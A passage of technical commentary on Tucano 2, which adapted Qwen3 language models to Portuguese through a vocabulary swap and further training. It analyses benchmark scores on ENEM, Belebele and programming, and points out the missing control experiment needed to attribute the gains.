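Much of what Qwen3 had learned survived the change of vocabulary. After the swap and before any further training, the smallest model answered 42.1 per cent of the ENEM questions correctly, down from 49.5. Tucano 2's own 0.6-billion-parameter model had the same vocabulary and had trained on 408 billion tokens, most of them Portuguese, but it got only 23.6 per cent, where guessing gives 20. The facts and skills that ENEM requires must therefore have been in Qwen3's layers, and the model could still use many of them with the new embeddings.

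In a more dramatic example, the largest model's ENEM score fell from 77.6 to 36.0 after the swap, below the scores of the two smaller models, and then recovered to 77.5. Fifty billion tokens of Portuguese are very unlikely to have taught it the material again, since the model trained from scratch had read far more of the same collection and learned almost none of it. The largest model more likely kept the knowledge throughout but at first could not retrieve it through the new embeddings.

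After its Portuguese training, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 30.8 on the harder tests, while the model trained from scratch scored 1.0. On the easier tests they scored about the same, 39.9 and 40.3. A few hundred billion tokens are evidently enough for a model to learn to write plausible Portuguese, but the exams require much more. This comparison is good evidence for starting from a strong existing model, but it provides little evidence about the vocabulary, because both models use the same one.

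#### The missing control

The 3.7-billion-parameter model averaged 59.2 across all ten tests, against 57.9 for the original Qwen3. It gained five points on the easier tests and lost two on the harder ones. The average rose more for the smaller models, by 3.4 points for the middle-sized model and 6.0 for the smallest.

The Tucano 2 team did not train a copy of Qwen3 on the same Portuguese text with its old vocabulary, so it is unclear how much of the five-point gain came from the new tokens and how much from the text. Curió's results suggest that training on Portuguese text alone can help a lot. Curió kept Llama 2's vocabulary and scores 59.0 on the easier tests, more than Tucano 2's best model, although Curió is about twice as large.

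The losses are equally hard to attribute, though some clearly came from the Portuguese training rather than the vocabulary swap. The smallest model's Belebele score fell from 65.0 to 59.1 when its vocabulary changed, then to 53.9 during the training meant to recover the loss. Qwen3 had learned from text in 119 languages, and training on Portuguese alone may have overwritten some of that knowledge.

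The largest Tucano 2 chat model scores 56.2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, compared with 42.3 for Qwen3's own chat model of similar size. On programming, it scores 47.6 and the Qwen3 model scores 86.6. *Tucano 2 Cool* attributes the weakness in programming to the small amount of code in the fine-tuning data, but the Portuguese-only pretraining or the new vocabulary could also have contributed.

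A fair control would also have to match the two copies on either words or tokens. Fifty billion tokens in Tucano 2's vocabulary are about 33 billion words, or roughly 64 billion tokens in Qwen3's. If both copies were trained on the same words, the one with the old vocabulary would need more computation, and if both were trained on the same number of tokens, it would get less Portuguese. Running both versions would show separately whether the new vocabulary makes a better model and whether it reduces the computation needed to train an equally good one. Larcher and colleagues came closest to this design, and their results suggest that it reduces the computation.
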